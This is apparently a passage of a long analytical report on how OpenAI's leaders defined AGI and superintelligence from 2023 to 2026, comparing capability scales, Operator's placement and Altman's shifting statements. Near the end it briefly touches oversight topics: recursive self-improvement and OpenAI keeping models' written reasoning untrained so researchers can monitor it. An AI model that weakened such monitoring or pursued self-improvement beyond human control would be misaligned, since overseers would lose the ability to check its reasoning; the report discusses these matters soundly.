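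The comparison group has changed since 2023. Morris and colleagues compared AI with skilled adults, whereas Burnell and colleagues chose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. An ordinary adult is easier to outperform than someone skilled in the field, so a percentile would not mean the same thing under the two plans.

This plan supplies much of what OpenAI's scale lacked, though most of it is still a proposal. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking, and said they were working with academics to fill them. They also avoided naming a score at which a system becomes AGI. They argued that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need more scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human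 ability.

### One system on both scales

The version of Operator that OpenAI launched in January 2025 is a good test of how the two scales work, because OpenAI published a score for it and OpenAI's leaders assigned it a level.

Operator easily meets the short description of Level 3 on OpenAI's scale, "systems that can take actions". It used screenshots of a web page to select its next action, then clicked or typed. In the demonstration, it searched for restaurant tables, filled a grocery cart and looked for basketball tickets.

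Operator does not meet Bloomberg's longer description, which involves several days of work on a user's behalf. The demonstration tasks were short errands, and Operator was designed to stop for confirmation before any step that would be hard to reverse and to have a person take over when a site required a login. Judging whether it qualifies therefore means first deciding which wording applies.

The second question is whether a system has to reach Level 2 before Level 3. OpenAI built Operator's model by training GPT-4o further to use a computer. GPT-4o had been the flagship product when staff heard that the company was still at Level 1. Perhaps the further training also made the model a Reasoner (Level 2). If it didn't, Operator was an Agent (Level 3) that had skipped a level, and the levels are better understood as a list of separate abilities than as successive stages.

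DeepMind's scale compares a model's performance with people's. OpenAI reported that the model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, against 72.4% for humans. To be Competent, it would have to do at least as well as the median skilled adult. It almost certainly did not, so it was at Level 1, Emerging.

Even this needs an assumption about how the human scores were spread, because the scores are shares of tasks completed, DeepMind's levels are percentiles of people, and the average does not give the spread. If everyone in the human group scored between 60% and 85%, Operator beat none of them. If a few scored 30% and most of the others scored 80%, it beat a few, though the human average might be the same. The result also depends on whether the people tested count as "skilled".

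Operator's generality is also unclear. It could be classed as Emerging Narrow AI because it has one skill, using websites. But it could be classed as Emerging AGI, the same category as ChatGPT, because people use websites to shop, bank, study and apply for jobs, and the underlying model could converse about almost anything. The 2023 paper gives no way to choose between the two.

The word "agent" itself causes confusion. On DeepMind's autonomy scale, an agent is fully autonomous, the highest grade, and the paper gives AI-powered personal assistants as an example that was not yet possible. Operator, which acted only when a person asked and checked back often, would be a consultant or perhaps a collaborator. OpenAI's leaders could truthfully call it the start of the third of their five levels, while a DeepMind researcher could put it on the first of five, even if both agreed about what it did.

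Aguilera Briones found the same pattern when he tested a stylized claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on performance but failed under three other kinds. It could not be judged under a definition based on economic value without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the exact results are tentative, but the Operator example suggests that the general point is sound.

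### The paper OpenAI did not publish

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 and wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the team had been "fleshing out" the company's framework of levels. He thought AGI an "overloaded phrase" that implied a simple yes or no, and he hoped that he and OpenAI would publish a related paper soon. Futurism's *The world is also not ready* credits him with an instrumental role in creating the scale, which goes further than his own description. It also reports that OpenAI was moving his team members to other groups.

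In June 2025 Kylie Robison reported in WIRED that OpenAI had an unreleased paper called *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which may well be the one Brundage had in mind. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025), which summarizes her story, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed over the definition of AGI and that the dispute had extended to OpenAI's unpublished research. Robison's sources thought the paper could complicate a declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Such a declaration would have changed Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI.

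If OpenAI had published a scale and placed its models near the bottom, Microsoft could have cited that against a later declaration of AGI. A five-level scale also makes it harder to name the day AGI arrived, which the contract required. But a careful paper published before any declaration could have given OpenAI some protection against the charge that its board had chosen a definition to suit the company's finances.

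The more precisely the paper defined the levels, the more it would have constrained OpenAI. If its wording was as loose as the 2024 phrases, the company could have defended placing a system like Operator at more than one level. Tests with pass marks would have let Microsoft, or anyone else, check the company's choice.

Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who profits from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks the result and who can change it. OpenAI's leaders wrote the 2024 scale, assigned their own models to its levels and kept the right to revise it, and OpenAI stood to gain from looking advanced. The assignments could still be right, since Operator could take actions and o1 was better at reasoning than earlier models, but there was only OpenAI's word that these abilities met the levels.

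## Superintelligence becomes the stated aim, 2025

Altman posted an essay, "Reflections", on his personal blog on January 6, 2025, a day after Bloomberg published the interview in which he called AGI "a very sloppy term". He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". TIME noted that OpenAI had until then emphasized that its mission was to build AGI, not superintelligence.

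OpenAI's leaders had written about superintelligence before, but mostly as a danger. In a 2015 essay Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed ways to govern superintelligence, which they described as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI also admitted that it did not know how to steer such systems reliably, and by January 2025 it had disbanded the team it had set up to work on the problem. In "Reflections" Altman still called for great care, but he presented superintelligence as the thing that would make everything else possible.

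Someone on X asked Altman whether the public should have a say on whether it wants superintelligence. He said he thought so and hoped a lot more public debate could start "very soon". In April 2026, 15 months after superintelligence became its stated aim, OpenAI argued at an event about its new blueprint on superintelligence that the public debate needed to begin.

### What Altman claimed in January

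A claim to know how to build AGI is hard to test before somebody has built it. Altman did not describe the method or say which traditional understanding of AGI he meant. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, set the Charter definition beside Altman's earlier phrase for AGI, "magic intelligence in the sky". TIME assumed that he meant the Charter definition. If so, he was confident of building systems that outperform people at most paid work, while placing OpenAI's best models around the second of its five levels. The two positions are compatible, since a company can know how to build something before it has done so, but he was asking readers to take a very large claim on trust.

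Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) suggests one reason why AGI had become less attractive as a goal. Altman recalled in the interview that OpenAI's early pitch to researchers "was just come build AGI", which he said worked because the idea was so heretical that it put off nearly everyone except talented and original people. By 2025 the idea was common. Elon Musk, who ran the rival company xAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had both said that AI could outsmart people by 2026. A company that wanted to stand out had some reason to name a larger goal, although nothing Altman wrote shows that this was his motive. Al-Sibai thought the essay resembled OpenAI's usual pitches to investors.

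Two weeks after "Reflections", Altman had to correct rumors that were more optimistic than his own claims. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote on X on January 20, and told his followers to cut their expectations "100x". Nolan (2025) explained in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* that the rumors came partly from hints OpenAI employees had posted about new reasoning models. Gwern Branwen, an AI writer, had then speculated that these models could produce training data for their successors and that OpenAI was close to automating AI research. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that many research problems remained unsolved.

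Altman's post was his clearest statement about AGI that year, because in it he denied that AGI existed. He did not define the term there either, but OpenAI's models presumably did not meet whatever definition he had in mind.

### From "weakly defined" to "doesn't matter"

In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, Altman returned to AGI and did not use the word superintelligence. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said OpenAI generally meant a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This is a lower bar than the Charter's, which requires systems to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a footnote, Altman said his use of the term was not intended to alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

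The three observations concern the economics of AI. The first is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two equal steps take a hundred times. The second is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If the price of training fell as fast, a company with a constant budget would gain one such step a year. The third is that the value of each additional step rises faster than exponentially. Altman needed this to justify the spending, because costs grow exponentially with each step and returns must at least keep up. None of the three observations defines a point at which AGI begins.

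Altman still treated AGI as a milestone when he addressed Congress. In written testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, he said that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, and that it would be the most powerful tool ever created. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but because AGI is loosely defined, it is hard to know what would have to happen by then for the forecast to be correct.

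On June 2, at a conference held by the data company Snowflake, Altman took a different line, saying "I think mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter" because people define it differently and the same person often does too. According to the fullest account, Evans's *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), he argued that people shown the current ChatGPT in 2020 would have called it AGI "for sure". He thought the date when anyone declared "victory" on AGI or superintelligence mattered much less than progress continuing along a "shockingly smooth" exponential for at least another five years. In Evans's account, he listed 2025, 2026 and 2028 as possible years for AGI. The transcript of a Reuters video in The Manila Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says 2026 will mark a breakthrough in AI-driven discovery* (2025) begins the list with 2024, which would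 mean he accepted that a declaration might already be justified.

He then offered his own test anyway. A system that could discover new science autonomously, or that was such a good tool that the world's rate of discovery quadrupled "or something like that", would satisfy any test for AGI he could imagine. This is a high bar. If scientific discovery became four times faster, society would hardly change "surprisingly little", as he had predicted in 2024 that it would when AGI arrived. He was probably describing something sufficient for AGI rather than the minimum, which he did not specify.

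Later in June Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that opens by claiming that humanity has passed "the event horizon" and "the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. In AI, takeoff means a period in which AI rapidly improves beyond the human level. Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He said that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

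The word "insights" makes the 2026 forecast quite weak, since one modest finding in one field might be enough to fulfill it. At the Snowflake conference, Altman had expected agents to help discover new knowledge the next year only "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways", according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025).

The essay's claim that a takeoff had begun rests on the use of AI to speed up AI research. Altman wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive. He called this use of AI a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human help, but conceded that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow, or at least slowish, takeoff. The productivity figure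 is self-reported, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

### What would count as superintelligence

Altman gave several descriptions of superintelligence in 2025, most of them about science. In "Reflections" he wrote that superintelligent tools could "massively accelerate scientific discovery" beyond what people can do on their own, which TIME took to be his main distinction between superintelligence and AGI. Checking whether this had happened would require a measure of the pace of discovery and a figure for "massively". The number of published papers would be a bad measure, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new. The number of new drugs that pass clinical trials would be better, but it trails the research by years.

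On the first episode of OpenAI's podcast, also in June, Altman gave a description that is easier to check. He suggested that a system capable of autonomous scientific discovery would represent superintelligence, according to BriefRead's summary of the episode, *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what's next*. One clear case might be enough to show that a system met this description. The system would have to choose and solve a problem without human direction, and specialists would have to confirm that the result was new and correct.

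But this ability is also half of the test for AGI that Altman had offered at the Snowflake conference that same month, so it counted as AGI on one occasion and superintelligence on another. In 2026 Altman linked it to AGI again, telling customers at a preview of OpenAI's Astra model that inventing new things was "a very AGI-like thing", as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports.

In August the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman what superintelligence meant and how people would know when OpenAI had reached it (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He described a system that did better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team, ran OpenAI better than he could, and was better than other people at their jobs. OpenAI could test the research part fairly well by giving the system half of the company's computing power and the research staff the other half, then comparing the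 models they produced after a year. No such experiment could test the system as chief executive, because there is only one OpenAI and its results depend heavily on luck and competitors. The clearest sign, though an indirect one, would be that the board put the system in charge and did not want to reverse the decision.

That month Altman also suggested that society itself might be the superintelligence, because people together have built tools that no individual could build (Cassel, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Sees a Future Beyond GPT-5 With Collective 'Superintelligence'*). On this view, society has been superintelligent for thousands of years.

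In an interview in Berlin in September, Altman told Jan Philipp Burgard, editor-in-chief of the newspaper Die Welt, that within a couple of years it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

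No one can show that people could never have made a particular discovery, only that they had not made it. The best available evidence would be a problem that many experts had failed to solve over decades. The phrase "on their own" is also ambiguous. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which concerns the number of colors needed to fill in a map, by using a computer to check far more cases than they could have checked by hand. Read literally, the description therefore already fit ordinary software half a century earlier. Altman presumably meant that the AI would supply the ideas as well as the labor.

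In the same interview, Altman said he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot, according to Politico Magazine's *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025). Some of the press reported this as a forecast about AGI. For example, midian182's *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030* explained AGI as AI "vastly smarter than humans", which most researchers would call superintelligence.

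The last description of the year came in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz for his Big Technology podcast (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*). Altman said that "we never defined" AGI, although OpenAI had defined it in the Charter, and proposed that everyone agree it had gone "whooshing by". He wanted to avoid leaving superintelligence undefined too, so he offered a "candidate definition", quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. It is a system that does a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can, "even with the assistance of AI".

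The last phrase makes this much stricter than the others. A person with access to the same system could do equally well by following its advice, so the system could do better alone only if the person's own decisions made things worse. In chess, a strong player working with a program could still beat the program alone for some years after computers beat the world champion, but eventually the player had little to add.

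One way to test this would be to put the system in an advisory role, record each time the person in charge overrules it, and check later who was right. The system would meet the definition if even the best people in the job did worse, on average, when they overruled it. A large laboratory might be able to keep such a record, but it would be far harder for a president, because voters disagree about what doing the job well means and nobody learns what the rejected decision would have led to. Altman also linked the three jobs with "or", so it is unclear whether a system that excelled only at running a laboratory would qualify.

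### Old AGI and new superintelligence side by side

A month before "Reflections", Heath complained in The Verge that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. One way to check this is to compare the main wordings by whom a system has to outperform and at what tasks.

| Term and source | Compared with | At what |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Charter (2018) | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work |
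| AGI, OpenAI's post of February 2023 | Humans, unspecified | Being "generally smarter" |
| AGI, *Three Observations* (February 2025) | Human level, to be matched | Problems in many fields |
| Superintelligence, "Reflections" (January 2025) | What people can do on their own | Scientific discovery and innovation |
| Superintelligence, Abram interview (August 2025) | OpenAI's researchers, Altman, other people in their jobs | AI research, running OpenAI, other jobs |
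| Superintelligence, Die Welt (September 2025) | People on their own | Scientific discoveries |
| Superintelligence, Big Technology (December 2025) | Any person, assisted by AI | Running a country, a major company or a large laboratory |

Heath's complaint holds for the benefits that Altman promised from superintelligence, which were much the same as those OpenAI had expected from AGI. In 2023 OpenAI expected AGI to increase abundance, speed up the economy and help discover new scientific knowledge. In "Reflections" Altman expected superintelligence to speed up discovery and increase abundance and prosperity.

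The August description is also close to the Charter definition. A system that is better than other people at their jobs outperforms humans at economically valuable work. The main addition is that it must beat the best people as well as typical ones. The Charter never specified which humans it meant, so some readers will have assumed the best.

Altman's December definition of superintelligence sets a much higher standard of performance than the Charter's definition of AGI, but for far fewer jobs, all of them done by talking, reading and deciding. A system could run a laboratory better than any human assisted by AI and still be unable to cook, nurse or build. If physical labor counts, that system might be superintelligent by Altman's definition but fall short of AGI by the Charter's.

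Most older definitions of superintelligence were more demanding than the ones Altman gave in 2025. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book Altman once called the best thing he had seen on the subject, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most of Altman's descriptions cover one domain, or require only that the system be better than humans by any margin. He had also lowered his definition of AGI to human-level work in many fields, and superintelligence now meant roughly what AGI used to mean.

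In fairness to Altman, he and his co-authors had used "superintelligence" since at least 2023 for something beyond AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much work as one of the largest corporations, and his December definition matches that description reasonably well. He was also answering questions aloud in most of these cases, and nobody defines a term exactly the same way every time they speak. But the aim of a company that spends on this scale matters, and by the end of 2025 Altman still had only a candidate for its definition.

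### One smooth curve

Altman would probably reply that it doesn't matter where anyone draws these lines. He made the best version of this argument in "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. This is true of exponentials. If ability grows by the same proportion every year, the curve looks the same from any year once the scale is adjusted, with slow progress behind and a steep climb ahead. Someone in 2020 and someone in 2025 would both put the threshold for AGI just ahead, and neither would be mistaken.

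In the interview with Abram, Altman measured progress by how long a task takes a top human expert, a measure that an observer could follow without using either word or settling what counts as AGI. A year earlier, he said, OpenAI's models could solve competition problems that took a professional mathematician seconds or minutes. By the summer of 2025 they had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose six problems take nine hours, or about an hour and a half each. He guessed that an important new theorem might take a top mathematician a thousand hours, so on this measure the models still had to improve by a factor of nearly 700.

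If this argument works, it also works against superintelligence. Altman accepted that at the Snowflake conference, where he dismissed the date of either "victory" as unimportant. Yet OpenAI had just adopted superintelligence as its aim, and it is odd to aim for a threshold if it doesn't matter where the threshold lies. Perhaps he meant only that OpenAI would keep building more capable systems. That would be consistent, but then nobody could establish whether OpenAI had reached its goal.

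"The Gentle Singularity" is also inconsistent about whether AI progress has thresholds. It describes progress as a smooth exponential, but says humanity has passed an event horizon, which an exponential curve does not have. Altman's safety plan in the same essay also depends on a threshold, because somebody has to decide when the alignment problem is solved. He proposed that developers first solve it, by making AI reliably pursue what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

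A line on a continuous scale can also be useful. A speed limit of 50 is as arbitrary as one of 48, but it works because everyone can measure speed and knows the limit in advance. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival and its board's power over AGI needed a similar line, and the lack of an agreed measure was a bigger problem for them than the gradual progress of AI.

Smooth progress in AI can also have abrupt effects. The important change may come when a person's corrections begin to make a system's decisions worse on average. Altman's December definition, though vague about presidents, is an attempt to mark that point. Until then, keeping a person in charge gives better results. After it, people would have to justify human control on other grounds, such as accountability or the possibility that the system's goals are wrong.

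## AGI as "not a super useful term", August 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4, on August 7, 2025. At the press briefing, Altman called it a "significant step along the path to A.G.I." and "very A.G.I.-like", according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). The same week, an interviewer on CNBC's Squawk Box asked him whether the model brought the world closer to AGI. CNBC reported that Altman answered, "I think it's not a super useful term."

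He gave two reasons. Companies and individuals define the term differently, and one common definition, AI that can do "a significant amount of the work in the world", has the problem that work keeps changing. He concluded that "it doesn't really matter", because people would rely on steadily improving models for more and more things.

The interviewer had only asked about direction, though, and a vague word can be good enough for that. Nobody has fixed the income at which a person becomes rich, but a pay rise clearly brings someone closer to being rich. Altman had made this kind of comparison himself at the briefing, so he could have answered yes.

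He also had his own definition of AGI, and CNBC reported that he thought GPT-5 fell short of it because the model could not keep learning by itself. A language model's internal settings stay fixed once its developers finish training it, so unlike a new employee, it does not get better at a job by doing it. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, also listed continuous learning among the things GPT-5 lacked, according to Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. People with different definitions could therefore agree that GPT-5 was not AGI, and on one of the reasons.

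Altman was already criticizing the term months before GPT-5 disappointed many users. In November 2024 he told a symposium held by FinRegLab, a research organization, that asking whether something is AGI or not "became too coarse as we get closer". He called AGI "a very sloppy term" in January 2025 and said in June that the question of what it is mostly didn't matter. Goldman counts GPT-5's release among the biggest causes of the industry's retreat from AGI talk, and the launch may explain why so many people noticed the CNBC remark.

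Brockman went further, telling WIRED that treating OpenAI as a project with an end date was "almost a category error", meaning a mistake about what kind of thing it is. A company, unlike a project, has no planned end. But OpenAI's early rules treated AGI as an endpoint. The Charter promised to help a rival that came close to AGI first, and the board had the power to determine when OpenAI had attained AGI.

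### An AI research intern and an automated researcher

On October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI announced its restructuring, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made public some of its internal research goals in a livestream (OpenAI, 2025). Pachocki said that the term AGI perhaps understated the change ahead. He thought superintelligence, which he described as systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes", could be less than a decade away.

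He then said OpenAI hoped to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 that would meaningfully speed up its own researchers by using a large amount of computing power. By March 2028 it hoped to have a "fully automated AI researcher" that could carry out larger research projects autonomously. Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

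When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Altman pointed to the second goal. He said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting several years. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying OpenAI would aim for the automated researcher by March 2028 and define what that meant, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

This prediction improved on most of what OpenAI's leaders had said about AGI, because it gave dates and concerned a job that OpenAI understands well from employing people to do it. The Information called it a "very specific prediction", but only the dates were specific. Pachocki did not say whether a tool that saved every researcher two hours a week would "meaningfully" speed up their work, or whether it would have to double their output. By Altman's account, the company still had to define the automated researcher.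 OpenAI would also run the tests and announce the result.

Journalists interpreted the first goal differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes a system that would accelerate human scientific research. TechRadar expected a public version of ChatGPT that could read a paper and suggest next steps. Pachocki had talked about speeding up the work of OpenAI's own staff. If that is the right reading, OpenAI could reach its goal without outsiders being able to see it.

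Pachocki measured progress as Altman had with Abram in August, by how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do. He put current models at about five hours, because they matched the best contestants in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. By a rough calculation, if a typical intern's task takes a 40-hour week, the five-hour figure would have to double three times in 11 months, or once every three or four months. If a "larger" research project takes a person three months, or about 500 hours, the figure would have to double between six and seven times in 29 months, or about once every four and a half months. On these assumptions, the two dates imply fairly similar rates of growth.

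The starting figure is the weak point, because five hours of contest problems might correspond to much less than five hours of research. Contest problems are clearly stated and a computer can grade the answers, whereas a researcher often has to decide what the problem is and may not know for weeks whether an idea worked. Brockman admitted the difference the following spring in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview published by Kantrowitz. He said OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, starting with mathematics and programming, and was still extending this to more open-ended work.

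In the same interview, Kantrowitz asked about the automated researcher due that fall, and Brockman described a system that would take on "the full end-to-end" of what one of OpenAI's research scientists does. He also said that people would be very involved in managing it, because a junior researcher left alone too long will probably go down a useless path. Doing a scientist's whole job sounds like the goal for 2028, but needing that much supervision sounds like the intern, so it would be hard to check the September 2026 goal without knowing which he meant.

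The new goals also differ from AGI because research is only one occupation. A system could be excellent at it and still fall far short of the Charter definition, which covers most paid work. Altman told the Stanford students in 2024 that people who ask for an AGI date want to know when their lives will be very different. They would not learn that, at least not directly, from the date when an automated AI researcher arrives.

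In August Altman had described superintelligence partly as a system that does better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team. The 2028 goal of one automated researcher is much less than that, but OpenAI could run as many copies as its computers allowed. If the copies could work together, the gap between the goal and Altman's superintelligence might depend mostly on the supply of chips. OpenAI's leaders seemed aware of this. During the livestream they said they could imagine the world wanting laboratories to study the matter together before a phase of recursive self-improvement, according to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety*. The researcher goal could have given OpenAI an occasion to stop and check, as the AGI threshold once did, but the company did not commit to using it that way.

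### "Okay, fine, we built AGIs"

While OpenAI was setting these goals, Altman also began talking as if AGI might already have arrived. In the transcript of *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published on October 8, he still placed it in the future, saying, "AGI will come. It'll go whooshing by." He repeated his 2024 argument that AGI would change the world less than people imagined. When Ben Horowitz, the firm's cofounder, suggested that it would not be the singularity, meaning a sudden break after which nothing is predictable, Altman agreed.

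He also said that when OpenAI has too little computing power for both research and products, research almost always comes first, because "we're here to build AGI". He was using the term to explain the company's priorities two months after dismissing it on television. The two positions are compatible, since a goal can guide how a company divides its resources even if it is too vague to show when the company has reached it.

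By December, Altman was speaking of AGI in the past tense. Windows Central reports that in the Big Technology interview in which he proposed that AGI had gone "whooshing by", he added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", and described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think OpenAI has done it. His "okay, fine" sounds more like an attempt to end an argument than a report of a result. *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* (Hiner, 2025) also quotes him calling AGI "very under-defined" and admitting that it was "very hard for all of us to stop using".

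It is also hard to reconcile with his view in August that a model that could not keep learning was not yet AGI. A profile published alongside the OpenAI livestream transcript reports that in March 2026 Pachocki described continual learning as "the thing that we're building". If OpenAI was still building it then, its December 2025 models presumably did not meet Altman's standard either.

Altman went a little further in *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), a profile in the February/March 2026 issue of Forbes, saying, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he took it back: "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." He said AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) quotes both statements. According to *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*, Nadella laughed when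 he heard the original claim. He thought AGI was still quite far away and said it wasn't up to him or Altman to declare it.

Altman's correction is more informative than his original claim. If OpenAI still needed many breakthroughs, even medium-sized ones, it had not built AGI in whatever sense he had in mind. It is less clear what he meant by a spiritual statement. The kindest reading is that the current models would have amazed OpenAI's founders, which is surely true but reflects what people expected in 2015. A literal claim would also have raised questions about Microsoft's rights under its contract, so Altman had reason to withdraw the claim whether or not he believed it.

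In the spring 2026 interview, Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had recently said that AGI had been achieved. Brockman said that many people would call the existing systems AGI, and that he would have done so himself if someone had shown them to him five years earlier. But he called the technology "very jagged", superhuman at writing code and still poor at some very basic tasks. He admitted that deciding where to draw the line was more a matter of feeling than of science. By his own definition, OpenAI was "like 70-80% there", and he thought it "extremely clear" that AGI would arrive within the next couple of years.

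He expected that the AI would still be jagged by then, but would have a higher floor, so that it could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This is looser than the Charter definition because it leaves out physical work and requires only that the AI can do the tasks, not that it outperforms people. It is also stricter, because it covers nearly all of the tasks it applies to, while the Charter asks only for most.

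The percentage is harder to interpret because a floor is a minimum. A system that is excellent at eight of ten kinds of computer work and useless at the other two would have an average of 80% and a floor of zero. Brockman may have meant something like the average, since he also said that new models around December 2025 had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. If he was measuring the same thing, OpenAI covered most of the distance in one round of releases and expected the last fifth to take up to two years. The slower pace would make sense, because the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest, but it means "70-80% there" is a poor guide to how much time remains.

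### The case for dropping the term

The best argument for Altman's view is the one he made at the FinRegLab symposium, that the question of whether a system is AGI became too coarse as AI improved. When AI was far from human level, every definition led to the same answer. Nobody thought the chatbots of 2015 were AGI. By 2026, when people most wanted to use the term, the answer depended on the definition. A listener who remembered Altman's early phrase about a median human could have said yes, while one who had the Charter in mind would have said no.

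The disagreement extends beyond OpenAI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* found that researchers in computing, cognitive science, policy and ethics often have their own understanding of AGI, which makes announcements about it hard to interpret. Altman admitted in an interview covered in Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* that he has several definitions himself.

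This is a good reason not to use the word without a definition, but a weaker reason not to answer the question, because a speaker can always name the definition. OpenAI was unusually well placed to do so because it had published one in 2018 and never withdrawn it. Altman could have told CNBC that GPT-5 was not highly autonomous and did not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His complaint that work keeps changing also has a standard remedy. Shopping habits change too, so statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods and updating it at intervals. OpenAI could likewise test its models against a fixed list of jobs as they were in a given year.

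The unevenness of AI's abilities is a harder problem, because no definition of AGI removes it. One system might be moderately good at everything, while another is brilliant at most things and hopeless at a few. People can reasonably disagree about which is closer to AGI, and a company choosing between them would learn more from a list of what each can do. Nick Patience of the research firm Futurum Group made roughly this point to CNBC, saying it was more useful to talk about specific capabilities.

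Altman's critics outside the industry had reached a similar conclusion before he spoke to CNBC. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists known for their skepticism about AI hype, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will lead to sudden effects. In their view, the economic effects depend on how quickly people adopt AI, and the dangers depend largely on how much power they give it. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no particular reason to act. Their agreement counts in Altman's favor because they have no interest in protecting OpenAI.

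Their argument applies less well to OpenAI than to the rest of the world, because a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have had consequences in 2025 under its contract with Microsoft. The argument also applies at least as strongly to superintelligence, a term Altman had not given up.

Some other skeptics agreed with Altman's conclusion but not his reasons. Patience called AGI "a bit of a distraction" promoted by companies that need to keep raising enormous sums, a criticism of companies like OpenAI. Altman had said that the definition didn't matter, but Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, wanted developers "forced to declare" how new products measure up to globally agreed metrics. Several of the executives who welcomed the change in Goldman's article run or advise businesses that sell specialized AI, so they had their own reasons to want investors to stop waiting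 for AGI.

### What the objections would need to show

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies were explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". He did not accuse anyone of bad faith, and Altman could agree with all of this. It is a criticism of dropping the term only if people take the danger less seriously when they stop hearing about AGI. Evidence for that would be a fall, caused by the change of language, in the staff or computing power OpenAI devotes to safety or in the attention lawmakers give the subject.

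The October livestream offers a little evidence the other way, because Pachocki spent several minutes on safety in the same talk in which he announced the research goals. He said that giving AI the right values was "definitely not solved yet". He also described an effort to keep models' written reasoning honest by not training them on what it ought to contain, so that researchers could read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's leaders could evidently discuss the dangers without relying on the term AGI. But a presentation takes less effort than research, and figures for spending on safety research would be stronger evidence.

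Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, questioned Altman's motives. He told Goldman that calling AGI "not a useful term" was a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. He compared it to "a cocaine salesman saying that it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug". He said it would be smarter for such companies to talk about AGI only in private with their investors.

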